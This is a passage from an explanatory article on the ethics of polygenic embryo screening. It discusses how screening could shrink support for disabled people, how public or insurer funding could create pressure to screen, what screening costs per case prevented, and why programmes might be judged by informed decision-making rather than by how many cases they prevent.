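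Sparrow describes how parents' ordinary choices could reduce other people's options. If far fewer deaf children were born, sign-language communities and services might shrink, and parents who declined screening would find it harder to raise a deaf child. A critic quoted by The Federalist similarly fears that screening would weaken research funding and support for people with the diseases it targets. For polygenic scores, both effects are still predictions, because there are too few screened children for any effect on services to be measurable yet.

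### Pressure through public or insurer funding

Public funding would reduce the inequality. Soni and Savulescu want regulators to make screening widely available so that its benefits do not depend on ability to pay. But whoever pays for screening may also hope to save on care, just as American states sterilised people partly to cut the cost of institutions and welfare.

At present the savings look poor for most couples. Preventing one case of type 1 diabetes would require 830 average couples to use screening. At $12,500 per couple, that would cost more than $10 million, before the cost of IVF. The cost per case prevented is lower for high-risk families. If screening halved an 11% risk of schizophrenia, about 18 couples would have to use it to prevent one case, which would cost about $230,000. A funder might well compare that with the cost of decades of care.

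A national health service would have more reason to compare the cost of screening with what it might save than an American insurer, whose customers often switch companies before any savings appear. American insurance does not currently cover embryo scores, so there is no programme that could show whether funding them leads to pressure to use them. GINA also bars American health insurers from requiring a genetic test. It would not stop a government from offering free screening and later cutting support for children whose conditions it considered avoidable, but nobody has shown that this is happening with embryo scores.

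The aim of a funded programme would matter as much as its price. *Prenatal Screening, Reproductive Choice, and Public Health* explains that programmes that aim to reduce the number of disabled newborns are especially open to the charge of eugenics. The alternative is to judge a programme by how many people made an informed decision, whatever they decided. A couple who understood the scores and declined them would then count as a success, whereas under a target for savings they would count as a failure and staff would have a reason to try to change the couple's minds.
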